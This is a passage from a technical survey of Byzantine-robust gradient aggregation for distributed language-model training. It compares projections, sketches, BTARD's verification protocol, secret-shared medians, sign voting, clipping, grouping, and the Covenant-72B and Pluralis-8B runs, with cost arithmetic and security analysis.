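where δ is the probability of failure. With n = 64, ϵ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, k is about 134,000, and the short vector takes up roughly half a megabyte. They prove that the bound on the rule's squared error then grows by a factor of (1 + ϵ)/(1 − ϵ), or 1.22. Their experiments used 50 clients, 100 rounds and only 4,096 numbers. To cover all the rounds with 99% probability at that size, ϵ must be about 0.55, and the factor is 3.5. The theory therefore allows a much larger loss than the 22% in the previous case.

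In those experiments, a central server received the full updates, projected them, computed weights from the projected vectors and applied the weights to the original updates. Projection changed the geometric median's accuracy on a 200-class image dataset by less than one percentage point wherever training converged. Its effect on Bulyan was equally small with 10% Byzantine clients, but with 30% it lowered accuracy by about 5 to 7 points under three of the four attacks. Under the fourth, Bulyan failed to converge with or without projection. Bulyan's own condition allows at most 11 Byzantine clients out of 50, and the 30% setting has 15. Zuo and colleagues tested an approximation of Bulyan, because they projected the updates and also replaced its second stage with a weighted average of whole updates.

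In one of the tests, the projection cut the time for aggregation with Krum from 8.7 seconds to about 0.17, even though it takes more arithmetic than computing the distances directly. Zuo and colleagues fill one eighth of the projection matrix with nonzero entries, so each parameter contributes to about 512 of the 4,096 sums. Directly computing all distances among 50 updates takes about 74 operations per parameter and update. The speedup probably reflects how well each program used the hardware, and computing a Gram matrix by matrix multiplication might have achieved much of it without any approximation.

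Some projections take less computation and memory than a dense matrix. A Count Sketch adds each parameter, with a random sign, to a randomly chosen one of k counters, which takes one addition per parameter and no stored matrix. In *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026) avoid large matrices by projecting each layer from both sides with two small ones. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, these small matrices needed 70 MB of memory, whereas a single dense matrix that halved the length of the gradient would have needed 37 TB.

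They also prove that if each layer is projected separately, the relative error for the whole vector is at most the average of the layers' errors, weighted by each layer's share of the squared length. The overall failure probability is at most the sum of the layers' failure probabilities. A worker can therefore project each layer as soon as the backward pass finishes it. In their measurements with one structured projection, projecting by layer gave an average inner-product error of 0.010, compared with 0.030 for projecting the whole vector at once, and used less than a third of the memory.

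### What an attacker can hide from a projection

The guarantees assume that the attacker chose its update without knowing the matrix. *Screen Before You Fetch* (Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker who knows the matrix can add an arbitrarily large vector to its update without changing the short version at all. This is possible because any projection from d numbers to k maps a space of at least d − k dimensions to zero, and the attacker can pick the vector from that space. With 70 billion parameters and a short version of 134,000 numbers, the space has nearly 70 billion dimensions.

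Rangwala and colleagues tested this in a network without a server, where each of 50 participants accepts a neighbour's model if it is close enough to its own. The models had 834,000 parameters, and each sketch had 400 numbers. When 40% of the participants were Byzantine and knew the sketch in advance, relying on the sketches alone raised the test error to 98%. Their system, SketchGuard, prevents the attack by having each participant publish a hash of its model before anyone draws the random seed for the sketch.

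A participant could still send a false sketch, such as a copy of the receiver's own. SketchGuard's receivers therefore download the full model of every neighbour that passes, recompute its sketch, ban the sender if the two sketches don't match, and repeat the distance test on the full model. The full-model test matters even when every participant sends a true sketch, because random error let attackers who placed their models 5% beyond the acceptance distance pass the sketch test 17.6% of the time. Without the full-model test, the error rate rose from 29% to 68%. With all the checks in place, the error stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the uncompressed method's.

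These checks require access to individual updates, which a weighted ring prevents. An all-to-all exchange would allow them while moving the same 276 GB. Because projections are linear, each shard owner could project the pieces it receives. The owners could then add their results for each worker and compare the total with the projection that worker originally sent, allowing for rounding. Because the weights are known in advance, the owners would not have to store the pieces. They could also sum the exact inner products as the pieces arrive and check at the end whether the approximate distances had led to the wrong selection.

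SketchGuard reduces traffic by having participants download full models only from neighbours that pass the test. When 30% of participants were Byzantine and the underlying test rejected their models, it transferred 70% as much data as a full exchange. It saved nothing when there was no attack or when the attackers' models were close enough to pass.

### Sampled coordinates

The simplest estimate compares only some of the coordinates. Workers could choose a million of the 70 billion parameters at random, exchange those values exactly and scale up the distances. That requires 2 MB per worker and almost no arithmetic.

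The estimate is right on average, but it can be far off when a few coordinates account for most of the distance. Shestakov and colleagues compared methods that each kept half as many numbers as the original. Sampling coordinates was as accurate as projection on random matrices, but not on real ResNet-18 gradients, where the average error in the inner product, relative to the product of the two lengths, was 0.20 with sampling and about 0.01 with the better projections. The angles between the gradients differed much less, by 1.4 degrees on average with sampling and roughly 0.5 to 1 degree with those projections. Part of sampling's larger error is therefore a common change of scale, which would affect all distances alike and might not change which updates a rule selects.

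The difference did affect training under attack. Shestakov and colleagues tested a rule that weights each worker by how well its gradient agrees with one computed on trusted data, and compressed the gradients to a tenth of their size. With no attack, sampling and projections both reached about 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When six of ten workers trained on swapped labels, accuracy was 83% and 84% with two kinds of projection and 55% with sampling. The rule also used the compressed gradients for the update, so the test doesn't isolate the effect on the workers' weights.

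An attacker can exploit sampling without knowing which coordinates the others will compare. If it changes only 1,000 of the 70 billion parameters, a random sample of a million misses all of them 98.6% of the time. A projection combines every parameter into the short vector, so a large change to even these few parameters would normally show up. When Rangwala and colleagues replaced their sketch with freshly sampled coordinates, models just beyond the acceptance distance passed 53% of the time, and without the exact test the error rate reached 86%.

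An attacker that knows in advance which coordinates will be sampled can behave honestly on those and do anything on the rest. Gillespie dropped coordinate sampling from an earlier design because participants could predict and influence the sample.

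## A robust all-reduce that checks its own participants

Dividing the aggregation among shard owners lets a Byzantine worker return a false result for the shard it owns, as well as send a false update. No aggregation rule prevents this, because the owner can ignore it. With f = 6 in the running example, dishonest owners would control 6.6 billion of the 70 billion parameters.

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) addresses both problems with BTARD (Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce), a protocol for groups that pool their computers without trusting one another. Workers use the all-to-all and all-gather exchange, and each owner applies centred clipping to its own shard. The workers then check one another's work with short messages whose size doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

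### One step of BTARD

1. Each worker computes its gradient on a batch determined by a public random seed, so any other worker could repeat the computation.
2. It splits the gradient into 64 pieces and broadcasts a signed hash of each.
3. It sends each piece to the owner of that shard, who compares the piece with its hash.
4. The owner applies centred clipping to the 64 pieces, repeating the passes until the result stops changing.
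5. The owner broadcasts a hash of its result and then sends the result to everyone.
6. The workers jointly draw a random number and expand it into a random direction z, with one entry per parameter.
7. For every shard, each worker computes its own clipped deviation from the result and broadcasts the inner product of that deviation with z. The 64 inner products for a shard must add up to zero.
8. The random number also selects m validators and m workers for them to check. Each validator skips its next gradient and instead recomputes the one that its assigned worker has just contributed. If the hashes or inner products don't match, it accuses that worker.

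The zero sum is a property of centred clipping. Write $x_i^{(s)}$ for worker i's piece of shard s and $v^{(s)}$ for the owner's result. The clipped deviations are

$$\Delta_i^{(s)}=\big(x_i^{(s)}-v^{(s)}\big)\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\|x_i^{(s)}-v^{(s)}\|}\Big).$$

One more pass would add the average of these deviations to $v^{(s)}$, so clipping has converged exactly when they sum to zero. To check the sum directly on every shard, each worker would have to collect all the updates, or 8.82 TB. BTARD checks it along one direction instead:

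$$\sum_{i=1}^{64}\big\langle z^{(s)},\Delta_i^{(s)}\big\rangle=0 .$$

Suppose a shard has two parameters, four workers send pieces for it, and τ = 1. The correct result is [2, 3]. The table gives the clipped deviations from this result and from two false ones.

| | Piece | From [2, 3] | From [2.1, 3] | From [2.08, 2.94] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | [1.4, 3] | [−0.6, 0] | [−0.7, 0] | [−0.68, 0.06] |
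| Worker 2 | [1.6, 3.5] | [−0.4, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.48, 0.56] |
| Worker 3 | [2, 2.5] | [0, −0.5] | [−0.1, −0.5] | [−0.08, −0.44] |
| Worker 4 | [10⁶, 3] | [1, 0] | [1, 0] | [1, 0] |
| Sum | | [0, 0] | [−0.3, 0] | [−0.24, 0.18] |
| Inner product of the sum with z = [0.6, 0.8] | | 0 | −0.18 | 0 |

The check catches the false result [2.1, 3] but misses [2.08, 2.94], because the deviations from the second result sum to a vector perpendicular to z. An owner who knew z in advance could choose such a result, and in a shard of 1.09 billion parameters could move the result in almost any direction and still pass. Owners therefore have to commit to their results, by broadcasting the hashes, before anyone knows z. If z is drawn afterwards, it has zero probability of being exactly perpendicular to the error.

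No single worker may choose z either. Each worker picks a random string and broadcasts its hash. Once all the hashes have arrived, the workers reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit, so the outcome is unpredictable if at least one worker is honest. If a worker sees the outcome early and refuses to reveal its string, the others ban it and start again.

The proofs assume that owners find the exact solution. In practice, owners stop after a finite number of passes and round their results, so workers must accept sums that are only close to zero. A dishonest owner can hide an error within this tolerance.

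### Accomplices and false accusations

A dishonest owner can also pass the check if another worker lies for it. In the example, worker 4's true inner product for the result [2.1, 3] is 0.6. If worker 4 reports 0.78 instead, the total is zero, so the check passes. The owner holds worker 4's piece and could expose the false number, but it stays silent because the two are colluding. A validator that recomputes worker 4's gradient can also recompute the inner product, and the mismatch incriminates both worker 4 and the owner.

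In the running example with f = 6 and four validators per step, each time a Byzantine worker cheats, an honest validator has a 5.8% chance of checking it. The worker can therefore cheat about 17 times on average before the others ban it. Cheating less often lets it stay longer but doesn't increase this number, because the workers choose whom to check only after the cheating worker has committed to its update.

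Until a validator finds the accomplices, another check limits the damage. Workers broadcast how far their pieces are from each result, and if more than half report a distance above a set limit, all the workers repeat that shard's aggregation. This requires each worker to receive the other 63 pieces of the shard, which total 138 GB, half of a normal step's traffic.

Validators may be Byzantine themselves. When one accuses a worker, all the others recompute the disputed gradient and ban whichever of the two was lying. Some violations leave no public evidence, such as failing to send a piece to one particular owner. The affected worker can then have the offender removed, but is removed as well. If Byzantine workers use this against honest ones, they reduce their own share of the workers. For example, 6 out of 64 becomes 5 out of 62 after one such exchange.

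In an open run, a banned attacker could return under a new name. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest a probation period in which newcomers compute gradients that the others check but don't use, until T of them have passed. Suppose an attacker with one computer supports two identities and computes honest gradients for them on fractions p and 1 − p of the steps. The expected number that survive probation is

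$$p^T+(1-p)^T ,$$

which is less than 1 for any T > 1 unless p is 0 or 1. The attacker does best by supporting one identity honestly. This part of the design is a heuristic, and the convergence proofs don't cover it.

### What the checks cost

Each worker sends and receives traffic of order d + n². The d term comes from exchanging the pieces and results, which takes 276 GB in each direction in the running example. The n² term comes from each of the n workers broadcasting a few numbers per shard, all of which every worker receives.

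With 32-byte hashes and 4-byte numbers, a worker broadcasts about 2.7 KB per step: 2 KB of hashes for its pieces, 0.5 KB of inner products and distances, and a few short messages. All 64 workers broadcast a total of 172 KB. These messages spread by gossip, with each worker relaying them to a few neighbours. If it has eight, it sends about 1.4 MB, or 0.0005% of its gradient traffic. Gossip traffic would equal gradient traffic only at roughly 30,000 workers.

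Several larger costs don't appear in this formula.

- **Validation.** Four validators out of 64 workers use 6.25% of the computing power, or 128 of the 2,048 GPUs.
- **Clipping passes.** If each pass reads the pieces twice, ten passes take each GPU about 30 milliseconds at 3 TB/s, and 50 take about 150. An owner could instead compute the Gram matrix of its 64 pieces and the starting point once and run the passes on that.
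- **Synchronisation.** A simple implementation would stop all the workers several times per step. Gorbunov and colleagues reduce this to two synchronisation points, one just before aggregation and one in a background task that runs while the workers compute their next gradients.
- **Memory.** Each worker keeps its own update for the inner products, 64 versions of its shard for the clipping, and the previous step's weights in case it has to recompute a gradient. Each takes 140 GB, for a total of 13 GB per GPU on top of the 39 GB of training state.
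- **Hashing.** A worker hashes its own update, the pieces it receives and the finished shards, about 420 GB per step. At 2 GB/s per processor core, this would keep 400 cores busy for half a second.

Clipping each layer separately would save buffer memory and waiting time. With 80 layers, it would also require about 80 times as many short messages, but these would total only about 110 MB per worker.

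Recomputation may be the hardest part to carry over to large models. Two hashes match only if the gradients agree in every bit, including rounding errors, which depend on the order of operations. A validator with 32 GPUs would have to repeat the operations of another 32 GPUs in exactly the same order, which requires deterministic software and probably identical hardware. Otherwise, differences in rounding would lead honest workers to accuse one another.

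### Even noise and shared data

Clipping each shard with the same radius works well only if the shards are about equally noisy. Gorbunov and colleagues assume that for any sufficiently large set of s parameters, the variance of the gradient is at most

$$\frac{s}{d}\,\sigma^2 .$$

Each shard then has at most its proportional share of the noise, σ²/64. If most of the noise falls on one shard instead, a radius small enough for the other shards will remove much of the honest signal from the noisy one, and a radius large enough for the noisy shard will let attackers distort the others more. In the worst case, σ² must be d times the true total variance for the condition to hold.

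Assigning parameters to shards at random removes the need for this assumption, because a random subset has a proportional share of the noise on average. But scattering 70 billion parameters would slow memory access. Giving each owner 1/64 of every layer is simpler and evens out the differences between layers, but not those within a layer.

Validators also need access to every other worker's data to recompute gradients. This suits a run in which all workers draw from the same public corpus, and the random seed stops a worker from choosing its own batch, but the need for access rules out sites that train on private data. Even without this requirement, no method can guarantee arbitrarily high accuracy when honest workers have different data, because a Byzantine worker can pass off its deviation as an ordinary difference in data.

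Under these assumptions, and with a limit on how often very large noise occurs, BTARD reaches an expected squared gradient length of a² after a number of steps of order

$$\frac{L\Delta}{a^2}+\frac{L\Delta\sigma^2}{n\,a^4}+\frac{n^2\varepsilon\,\sigma^2}{m\,a^2}.$$

L bounds how fast the gradient changes, and Δ is the gap between the initial loss and its lower bound. The first two terms also apply to ordinary training without Byzantine workers. The third comes from the attacks and becomes negligible next to the second as the target a shrinks. For centred clipping with momentum but no bans, the corresponding term is εσ²/a⁴, which does not become negligible.

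The improvement comes from the bans. This bound applies when nobody knows how many workers are attacking at a given step. To prove it, Gorbunov and colleagues set the clipping radius to infinity, so the owners compute a plain average, and the distance check and the validators provide all the protection. The theorem also requires f ≤ 0.1(n − m), which allows up to six Byzantine workers out of 64 with four validators.

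Gradient noise in language models often has heavier tails than the theorem permits. A variant in which workers also clip their own gradients can handle this, but the proof covers only convex problems, and neural network training is non-convex.

### What the experiments measured

The main tests trained ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers. The seven Byzantine workers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked on every step until the others banned them, which usually took fewer than 150 steps. When selected as validators, they never accused anyone.

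With strong clipping (τ = 1), one validator was enough for training to recover from every attack except the one from *A Little Is Enough*, in which attackers stay within the normal spread of honest values. That attack required two validators. When only three workers were Byzantine, or when the seven attacked only every tenth step, one validator was enough for every attack.

The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and the original centred clipping with a trusted server were tested for comparison, and they failed against most of the attacks. None of them can ban a worker, so the comparison mostly shows the value of removing attackers, not of clipping each shard separately.

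Without an attack, final accuracy at τ = 1 was 0.6% lower than with an ordinary all-reduce, and at τ = 10 it was 0.1% higher. The coordinate-wise median didn't converge even without an attack. Each worker averaged only eight images per step, and small batches increase the median's bias, so this result may not apply to workers with large batches. Stopping the clipping early also reduced accuracy. Without an attack, clipping at τ = 1 always converged within 50 passes.

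The language-model test used ALBERT-large, which has about 18 million parameters, on 16 machines with one GPU each. Without attacks, the training loss was at most 1.3% higher than with an ordinary all-reduce. With seven Byzantine workers and one validator, the model recovered from every tested attack in much less time than retraining would have taken. Gorbunov and colleagues did not test the attack from *A Little Is Enough* on the language model because the attackers would have needed an extra all-reduce on every step. That attack had required a second validator on ResNet-18.

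A full ALBERT-large step took 28.6 seconds. In separate timings, ten clipping passes took 0.60 seconds on an eight-core processor and 0.056 seconds on a GPU. Clipping normally needed at most ten passes, but two to three times as many during attacks, so Gorbunov and colleagues put the worst-case overhead on the processor below 3% without an attack and below 4% during one. These percentages exclude the computation spent on validation. The paper attributes 4.6 seconds of each step to aggregation, which is far more than clipping took in the separate timings and probably includes other work.

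The largest test used 64 machines, the same number as in the running example, with 31 of them Byzantine and four validators. The honest workers banned all 31 within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its normal curve after about 150 steps. Nearly half the machines were Byzantine, well beyond the 10% that the theorem covers, but the result rests on one run for each of two attacks.

The running example has almost 4,000 times as many parameters as ALBERT-large. Gorbunov and colleagues chose ALBERT-large because its layers share their weights, which keeps the gradient small relative to the computation. A model of the same depth and width without shared weights would have far more gradient to exchange and clip for each second of computation. The tests also used workers with a single GPU, so they did not cover reproducing a gradient across 32 GPUs or fitting the extra copies into memory.

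### Giskard: a serverless median that hides the updates

In BTARD, each shard owner sees the other participants' gradients for its shard, which can reveal private training data. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes a serverless protocol that keeps the gradients secret. It finds the coordinate-wise median by repeatedly counting the values below a threshold, as the 16-pass method for a ring does.

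Each participant splits its yes-or-no answer into secret shares and sends them to a small committee. The committee verifies that the hidden answer b is 0 or 1 by checking that b(1 − b) = 0, so a Byzantine participant can change a count by at most one. A tree of committees sums the counts, and the top committee adds random noise for privacy before revealing the total. The protocol works as long as fewer than a quarter of the participants are Byzantine. Because nobody recomputes a gradient, the protocol doesn't need shared data, but it also can't tell which participants submitted false updates.

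Touat and colleagues calculated network traffic by counting the numbers that their implementation exchanges, and they modelled the running time. They don't report measured traffic. With 1,000 participants, 10% of them Byzantine, and ten rounds of halving, the busiest participant sends and receives a total of 392 GB to find the median of a single parameter, whereas BTARD's 551 GB, also counting both directions, covers all 70 billion parameters.

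As the number of participants grows from 1,000 to a million, Giskard's traffic per parameter rises only about fivefold, to 1.99 TB, while that of a single-committee design rises more than 500-fold. Generating the privacy noise accounts for 89.5% of the 1.99 TB, so without it the traffic would still be about 0.2 TB per parameter. Total traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so aggregating full gradients of a billion-parameter model is far from practical. The tests of accuracy under attack ran the median without the encryption, on small image datasets.

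## Changing the rule or shrinking the update: votes, clipped sums and compression

BTARD and Giskard both handle full-sized updates and add checks or encryption around the aggregation. Workers can also reduce computation and communication by sending votes or clipped updates, which only need to be summed, so workers can add them up in a ring. Heavy compression makes updates so small that every worker can download everyone else's.

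### Voting on signs

Fang and colleagues designed a sign vote for rings called BRACE (Byzantine-robust ring-all-reduce). It has four phases:

1. Each worker replaces every value in its gradient with its sign, +1 or −1.
2. The workers add up the signs in an ordinary ring reduce-scatter.
3. The worker holding the totals for a shard turns each one into +1 if it exceeds a threshold λ, and into −1 otherwise.
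4. An all-gather sends these results to everyone, at one bit per parameter.

If each number in the partial sums takes m bits, a worker sends

$$\frac{d\,(n-1)(m+1)}{n}\ \text{bits}$$

per step, compared with 2md(n − 1)/n for an ordinary ring. In the running example the totals lie between −64 and 64, so one byte is enough, and each worker sends 77.5 GB instead of 276 GB.

An all-to-all would send even less data, because a vote takes one bit while a partial sum takes several. Each worker would send 8.6 GB of votes to the shard owners and 8.6 GB of results, or 17.2 GB in total. It also would not need BRACE's assumption that workers relay partial sums faithfully, though a dishonest owner could still falsify its own shard.

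Fang and colleagues tested BRACE on small image classifiers with 100 workers, 20 of them malicious, and λ = 5. On CIFAR-10, its test error stayed between 24% and 26% under all eight attacks, while error reached 89% with an ordinary ring and 38% with a plain majority vote on signs. The gap between BRACE and the plain vote is puzzling because, if no gradients are exactly zero, the two disagree only when 50, 51 or 52 workers vote +1. It is unclear from the experiment why such near-ties should matter so much.

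In a separate test on small pictures of clothing, BRACE withstood 40% malicious workers but failed at 45%. Simple arithmetic makes a limit of this kind likely. If f workers always vote the wrong way and each honest worker votes the right way with probability p, the correct side usually wins only if

$$p>\frac{n}{2(n-f)} .$$

With 20 malicious workers out of 100, p must exceed 62.5%, rising to 83% with 40 and 91% with 45. The threshold λ changes these figures slightly.

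In the running example with f = 6, p must exceed 55%. If the gradient noise is normally distributed, the true gradient must be at least 0.13 standard deviations from zero. A large model probably has many parameters with weaker gradients than that, and on those the six colluding workers would usually decide the vote. The convergence theorem for BRACE rules this out by assumption. It requires every total to exceed λ more than half the time, which can't be right for parameters whose gradient is negative. The intended condition is presumably that the vote is correct more often than not, which may not hold under attack.

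Discarding magnitudes can also reverse the direction of a step even when every worker is honest. Suppose three workers have gradients of +10, −1 and −1 for a parameter. The mean is about +2.7, but the vote gives −1. Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022) note in *Variance Reduction Is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers* that training on signs has no general guarantee of convergence. Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2026) write in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* that the existing guarantee for majority votes requires all honest gradients to follow the same single-peaked distribution.

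BRACE has a further problem that is unlikely to show up in small image classifiers. It returns −1 for any total from −λ to λ, including zero. If a language model has a separate table of input tokens, the vectors for tokens missing from a batch have gradients of exactly zero. BRACE as written would move all of these vectors by a full step in the same direction, on every step. Returning zero for inconclusive votes would fix this, but each result would then need a second bit.

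### Clipping each update before adding it

Norm clipping keeps the relative sizes of the values within an update and limits only its total length, or norm:

$$F=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\|x_i\|}\Big).$$

Clipping each worker's update and averaging the results is one pass of centred clipping with zero as the reference point. If every worker clips its own update, a ring all-reduce can add the clipped updates.

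With a fixed limit τ, the workers don't need to exchange anything else. But gradients change in size during training, so it may be better to set τ to the median norm. Each worker then broadcasts its norm as a 4-byte number, or 256 bytes for all 64 workers. As with distance-based rules, the waiting is a bigger burden than the traffic, because each worker has to keep its 140 GB update until the backward pass ends.

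Many large training runs already clip the gradient after summing it across workers, but this doesn't limit any one worker's share of the sum. If one worker's update is a million times longer than the others, it determines the sum's direction, and clipping only shortens the step in that direction.

Clipping before the sum has a different weakness. A Byzantine worker can report a norm of 1 and contribute an update with a norm of a million, since nobody in a ring sees that update separately. If all 64 workers respect the limit τ, the norm of the sum cannot exceed 64τ, so a larger norm proves that somebody cheated. But honest updates that consist mostly of independent noise add up to a norm of only about 8τ, so a cheating worker could contribute an update more than 50 times the limit without pushing the sum past 64τ.

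An update's norm can be trusted only if someone other than the sender has seen the update. After an all-to-all, the shard owners can add up squared lengths to get the norm, just as they add up partial distances. This takes another 256 bytes per owner, but the all-to-all already delivers everything a median needs, so clipping no longer uses less traffic than a median.

Clipping by the full norm still makes shard owners wait until that norm is known. With 64 shards, the owners can avoid this wait by clipping each piece to a norm of τ/8 as soon as it arrives. The squared limits add up to τ², so no worker's total contribution can have a norm above τ. This works well if an honest update's norm is spread evenly over the shards. Otherwise, the owners shorten honest pieces too.

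Even correct clipping limits only how far an attacker can push, not in which direction. Suppose every honest update has length τ but consists mostly of noise around a true gradient g. Six Byzantine workers send updates of length τ pointing directly against g. On average they cancel the other 58 workers if

$$\|g\|=\frac{6}{58}\,\tau\approx 0.10\,\tau ,$$

and reverse the step if g is any shorter. Large batches help because they make the true gradient a greater part of each update.

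Some methods discard the longest updates instead of shortening them. Gorbunov and colleagues object that attackers can keep their updates within the normal noise, so that they aren't long enough to be discarded. Gupta and colleagues note that one such method, which also compresses the updates, assumes that very large gradients are rare.

### Averaging in small groups

A third option is to average the updates within small groups and apply a robust rule to the group averages. With n workers in groups of s, the rule compares n/s vectors. For 64 workers, groups of four reduce the number of pairs from 2,016 to 120.

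The price is the same as for summing within a site: one bad worker spoils its whole group. In the worst case every Byzantine worker is in a different group. A median needs more than half the groups to be clean:

$$f<\frac{n}{2s},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \varepsilon<\frac{1}{2s}.$$

Putting workers in groups of four reduces the tolerated fraction of bad workers from just under 1/2 to just under 1/8. If the rule rejects six groups because each contains one bad worker, it also discards the work of 18 honest ones.

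Averaging does make honest vectors more alike. If their noise is independent, the squared spread σ² of single updates falls to σ²/s. This partly makes up for the higher share of bad vectors. The lower bound of Allouah and colleagues on κ, applied to n/s vectors, is f/(n/s − 2f). Multiplying it by the reduced spread gives the smallest squared error that any rule can guarantee:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{s}\cdot\frac{f}{n/s-2f}=\frac{f\,\sigma^2}{n-2fs}.$$

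The denominator shrinks as s grows, so by this measure grouping always makes the worst case worse.

| Workers per group | Groups | Pairs to compare | Largest f | Smallest guaranteed squared error at f = 6 | Pieces each shard owner holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 2,016 | 31 | 0.12 σ² | 140 GB |
| 2 | 32 | 496 | 15 | 0.15 σ² | 70 GB |
| 4 | 16 | 120 | 7 | 0.38 σ² | 35 GB |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 3 | none | 17.5 GB |

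The table assumes that the attacker can spread its workers over as many groups as possible. Random faults do less damage, since two may fall in the same group, but not so much less that groups of eight become safe, because six random faults still corrupt an average of 4.5 of the eight groups.

Grouping saves memory but does not reduce the traffic per worker. With groups of four, a worker sends 105 GB in the reduce-scatter within its group and then 33 GB to its counterparts in the other 15 groups. The total is 138 GB, the same as in an all-to-all among 64 workers, but each worker exchanges data with only 18 others instead of 63.

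For some rules, the gain in accuracy may also outweigh the worse guarantee. In the earlier example, where honest workers send +1 or −1, the average of four of these values is often exactly 0, so the median of such averages is usually 0 or close to it.

Random regrouping on every step can also help identify Byzantine workers. With six Byzantine workers and groups of four, an honest worker shares its group with at least one of them 26% of the time. The chance of this happening ten times in a row is less than two in a million. If the rule can detect a spoiled group, a worker whose group looks wrong on ten consecutive steps is very likely to be the cause. Attackers can make themselves harder to identify by misbehaving only occasionally.

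### Covenant-72B: updates small enough for everyone to download

Covenant-72B, the 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over the internet, shows how much compression can change the problem. Lidin and colleagues combined compression with infrequent exchange. Each worker took 30 training steps alone, then calculated its pseudo-gradient Δ, the difference between its parameters before and after those steps.

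Before sending Δ, the worker added what it had left out of earlier messages. It then split the result into blocks of 4,096 values and kept only the 64 largest in each block, a method called Top-k. With e for the stored remainder and Q for rounding to two bits,

$$c=Q\big(\text{Top-}k(0.95\,e+\Delta)\big),\qquad e\leftarrow 0.95\,e+\Delta-c .$$

The worker sent c and kept the new e for the next round. With this technique, called error feedback, values too small to send now can accumulate and be sent later.

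Each transmitted value takes 14 bits: two for the value, and 12 for its position among the 4,096. One update is therefore

$$72\times10^{9}\times\frac{64}{4096}\times 14\ \text{bits}\approx 1.97\ \text{GB}.$$

The compression factor of 146 is relative to 32-bit numbers, so compared with 16-bit numbers it is 73. A more elaborate code could have encoded each position in about 7.4 bits, but Lidin and colleagues found that it added too much overhead.

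At this size a full all-gather becomes practical. With the same settings, each of the 64 workers in the running example would download 63 updates of 1.91 GB, or 121 GB per round. That is less than half of what an uncompressed ring all-reduce moves in a single step, and over 30 steps it averages 4 GB per step. The advantage shrinks as workers join, because each worker's download grows with n, and at about 145 workers one round would take as much traffic as one such all-reduce.

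Covenant's workers uploaded their updates to cloud storage. Each round, a validator chose up to 20 updates, and every worker downloaded them. Any worker could therefore have applied a median or Krum to the individual updates, but the run used a different procedure.

1. The validator ran quick checks on every submission, such as whether the worker was still in step with the shared model.
2. For a sample of workers, it measured the model's loss on small batches of data before and after applying the worker's update.
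3. It compared the improvement on the data assigned to that worker with the improvement on other data. An update that helped more on the other data earned a negative score, which discouraged workers from copying one another.
4. It combined the results with a running skill rating, similar to those for chess players, and selected the highest scorers.
5. The workers scaled the selected updates relative to their median norm and took a plain average.

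The last step is a form of norm clipping. Everyone has the updates, so everyone can compute the norms instead of relying on self-reported ones. With 20 contributors, one contributor can shift the average by at most a twentieth of the median norm. More than half of the contributors would have to collude to raise the median norm at will.

The loss test measures whether an update helps rather than whether it resembles the others, so unlike a median or Krum, it can reject a bad update even if most submissions are bad. But it depends on an honest validator, and each test requires running a 72-billion-parameter model, so the validator tested only a sample. An update that lowers the loss on ordinary text while planting a hidden behaviour could also pass.

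On average, 24.4 workers submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 contributed to the model. The finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B on several standard tests after training on roughly half as many tokens. This is good evidence that the procedure can support a real run with unvetted participants. It is weaker evidence that the procedure resists attacks, because nobody knows how many of the rejected submissions were malicious rather than late or faulty.

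Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds on average, after 20 minutes of computation, on links limited to 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads. At those speeds, uploading 1.97 GB would take 143 seconds and downloading 19 updates would take about 10 minutes, so either the links were faster or the messages were smaller than the description implies.

### Pluralis-8B: trusting the software

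The Pluralis-8B project took nearly the opposite approach to security. Avraham and colleagues trained this 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days in May and June 2026, with 330 machines from outside contributors as well as their own. They split the model into seven consecutive stages, and each machine held a copy of one stage. Contributors could join only the five middle stages. A typical middle stage had four machines run by Pluralis, the company behind the project, and 12 run by contributors.

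The machines trained their copies separately and exchanged weights instead of gradients. Every 20 steps, all the machines with a copy of the same stage sent the same 5% of its weights to Pluralis's own machines, which averaged them, weighting each sender's values by the number of training examples it had processed. The 5% rotated, so 20 rounds covered the whole stage. Contributors did none of the averaging, so they couldn't falsify the result as a dishonest shard owner could.

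The machines could falsify what they sent, though, and a weighted average puts no limit on the damage. The main protection was an admission server, which checked that each new machine ran an unmodified copy of the client program and gave it a signed credential that expired unless renewed. Pluralis could remove a misbehaving machine by refusing to renew its credential. This protection is only as strong as the software check, which has to verify a program on somebody else's computer. As the system is described, each machine also counts its own training examples, so a modified client could inflate its weight in the average.

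Most of the other safeguards also ran on the contributors' machines. The client shut down if it found invalid numbers in its gradients or failed two of its last three averaging rounds. It also clipped its stage's gradient, using a limit set by dividing the squared whole-model limit among the stages, as shard owners could do. Avraham and colleagues started with a whole-model limit of 1, which gives 1/√7 ≈ 0.378 for each of seven stages, then doubled the last stage's limit because its gradients were larger. This raised the combined limit to about 1.2. Clipping improves stability for an honest client, but a modified client can skip it and send arbitrary weights.

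The fault tests on a 1-billion-parameter model made machines time out or disconnect during the averaging, and training suffered only when participation fell below roughly 85%. None of the injected faults changed a value, so the tests did not cover wrong data.

Pluralis could easily have added a median. Its machines received every contributor's values separately, in 2 MB chunks, so they would only have needed to hold about 16 versions of a chunk before combining them. The copies also all exchanged the same 5% of their weights, so each parameter had a value from every copy to compare, which was not true of Covenant's updates.

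### Why a median fails when workers send different coordinates

Suppose five workers all have the gradient [1, 1, 1, 1, 1] and each may send only one value. To keep the average correct, they multiply that value by 5. Worker 1 sends [5, 0, 0, 0, 0], worker 2 sends [0, 5, 0, 0, 0] and so on. The mean is [1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. But for every parameter, four workers send 0 and one sends 5, so the coordinate-wise median is [0, 0, 0, 0, 0] and the model doesn't update.

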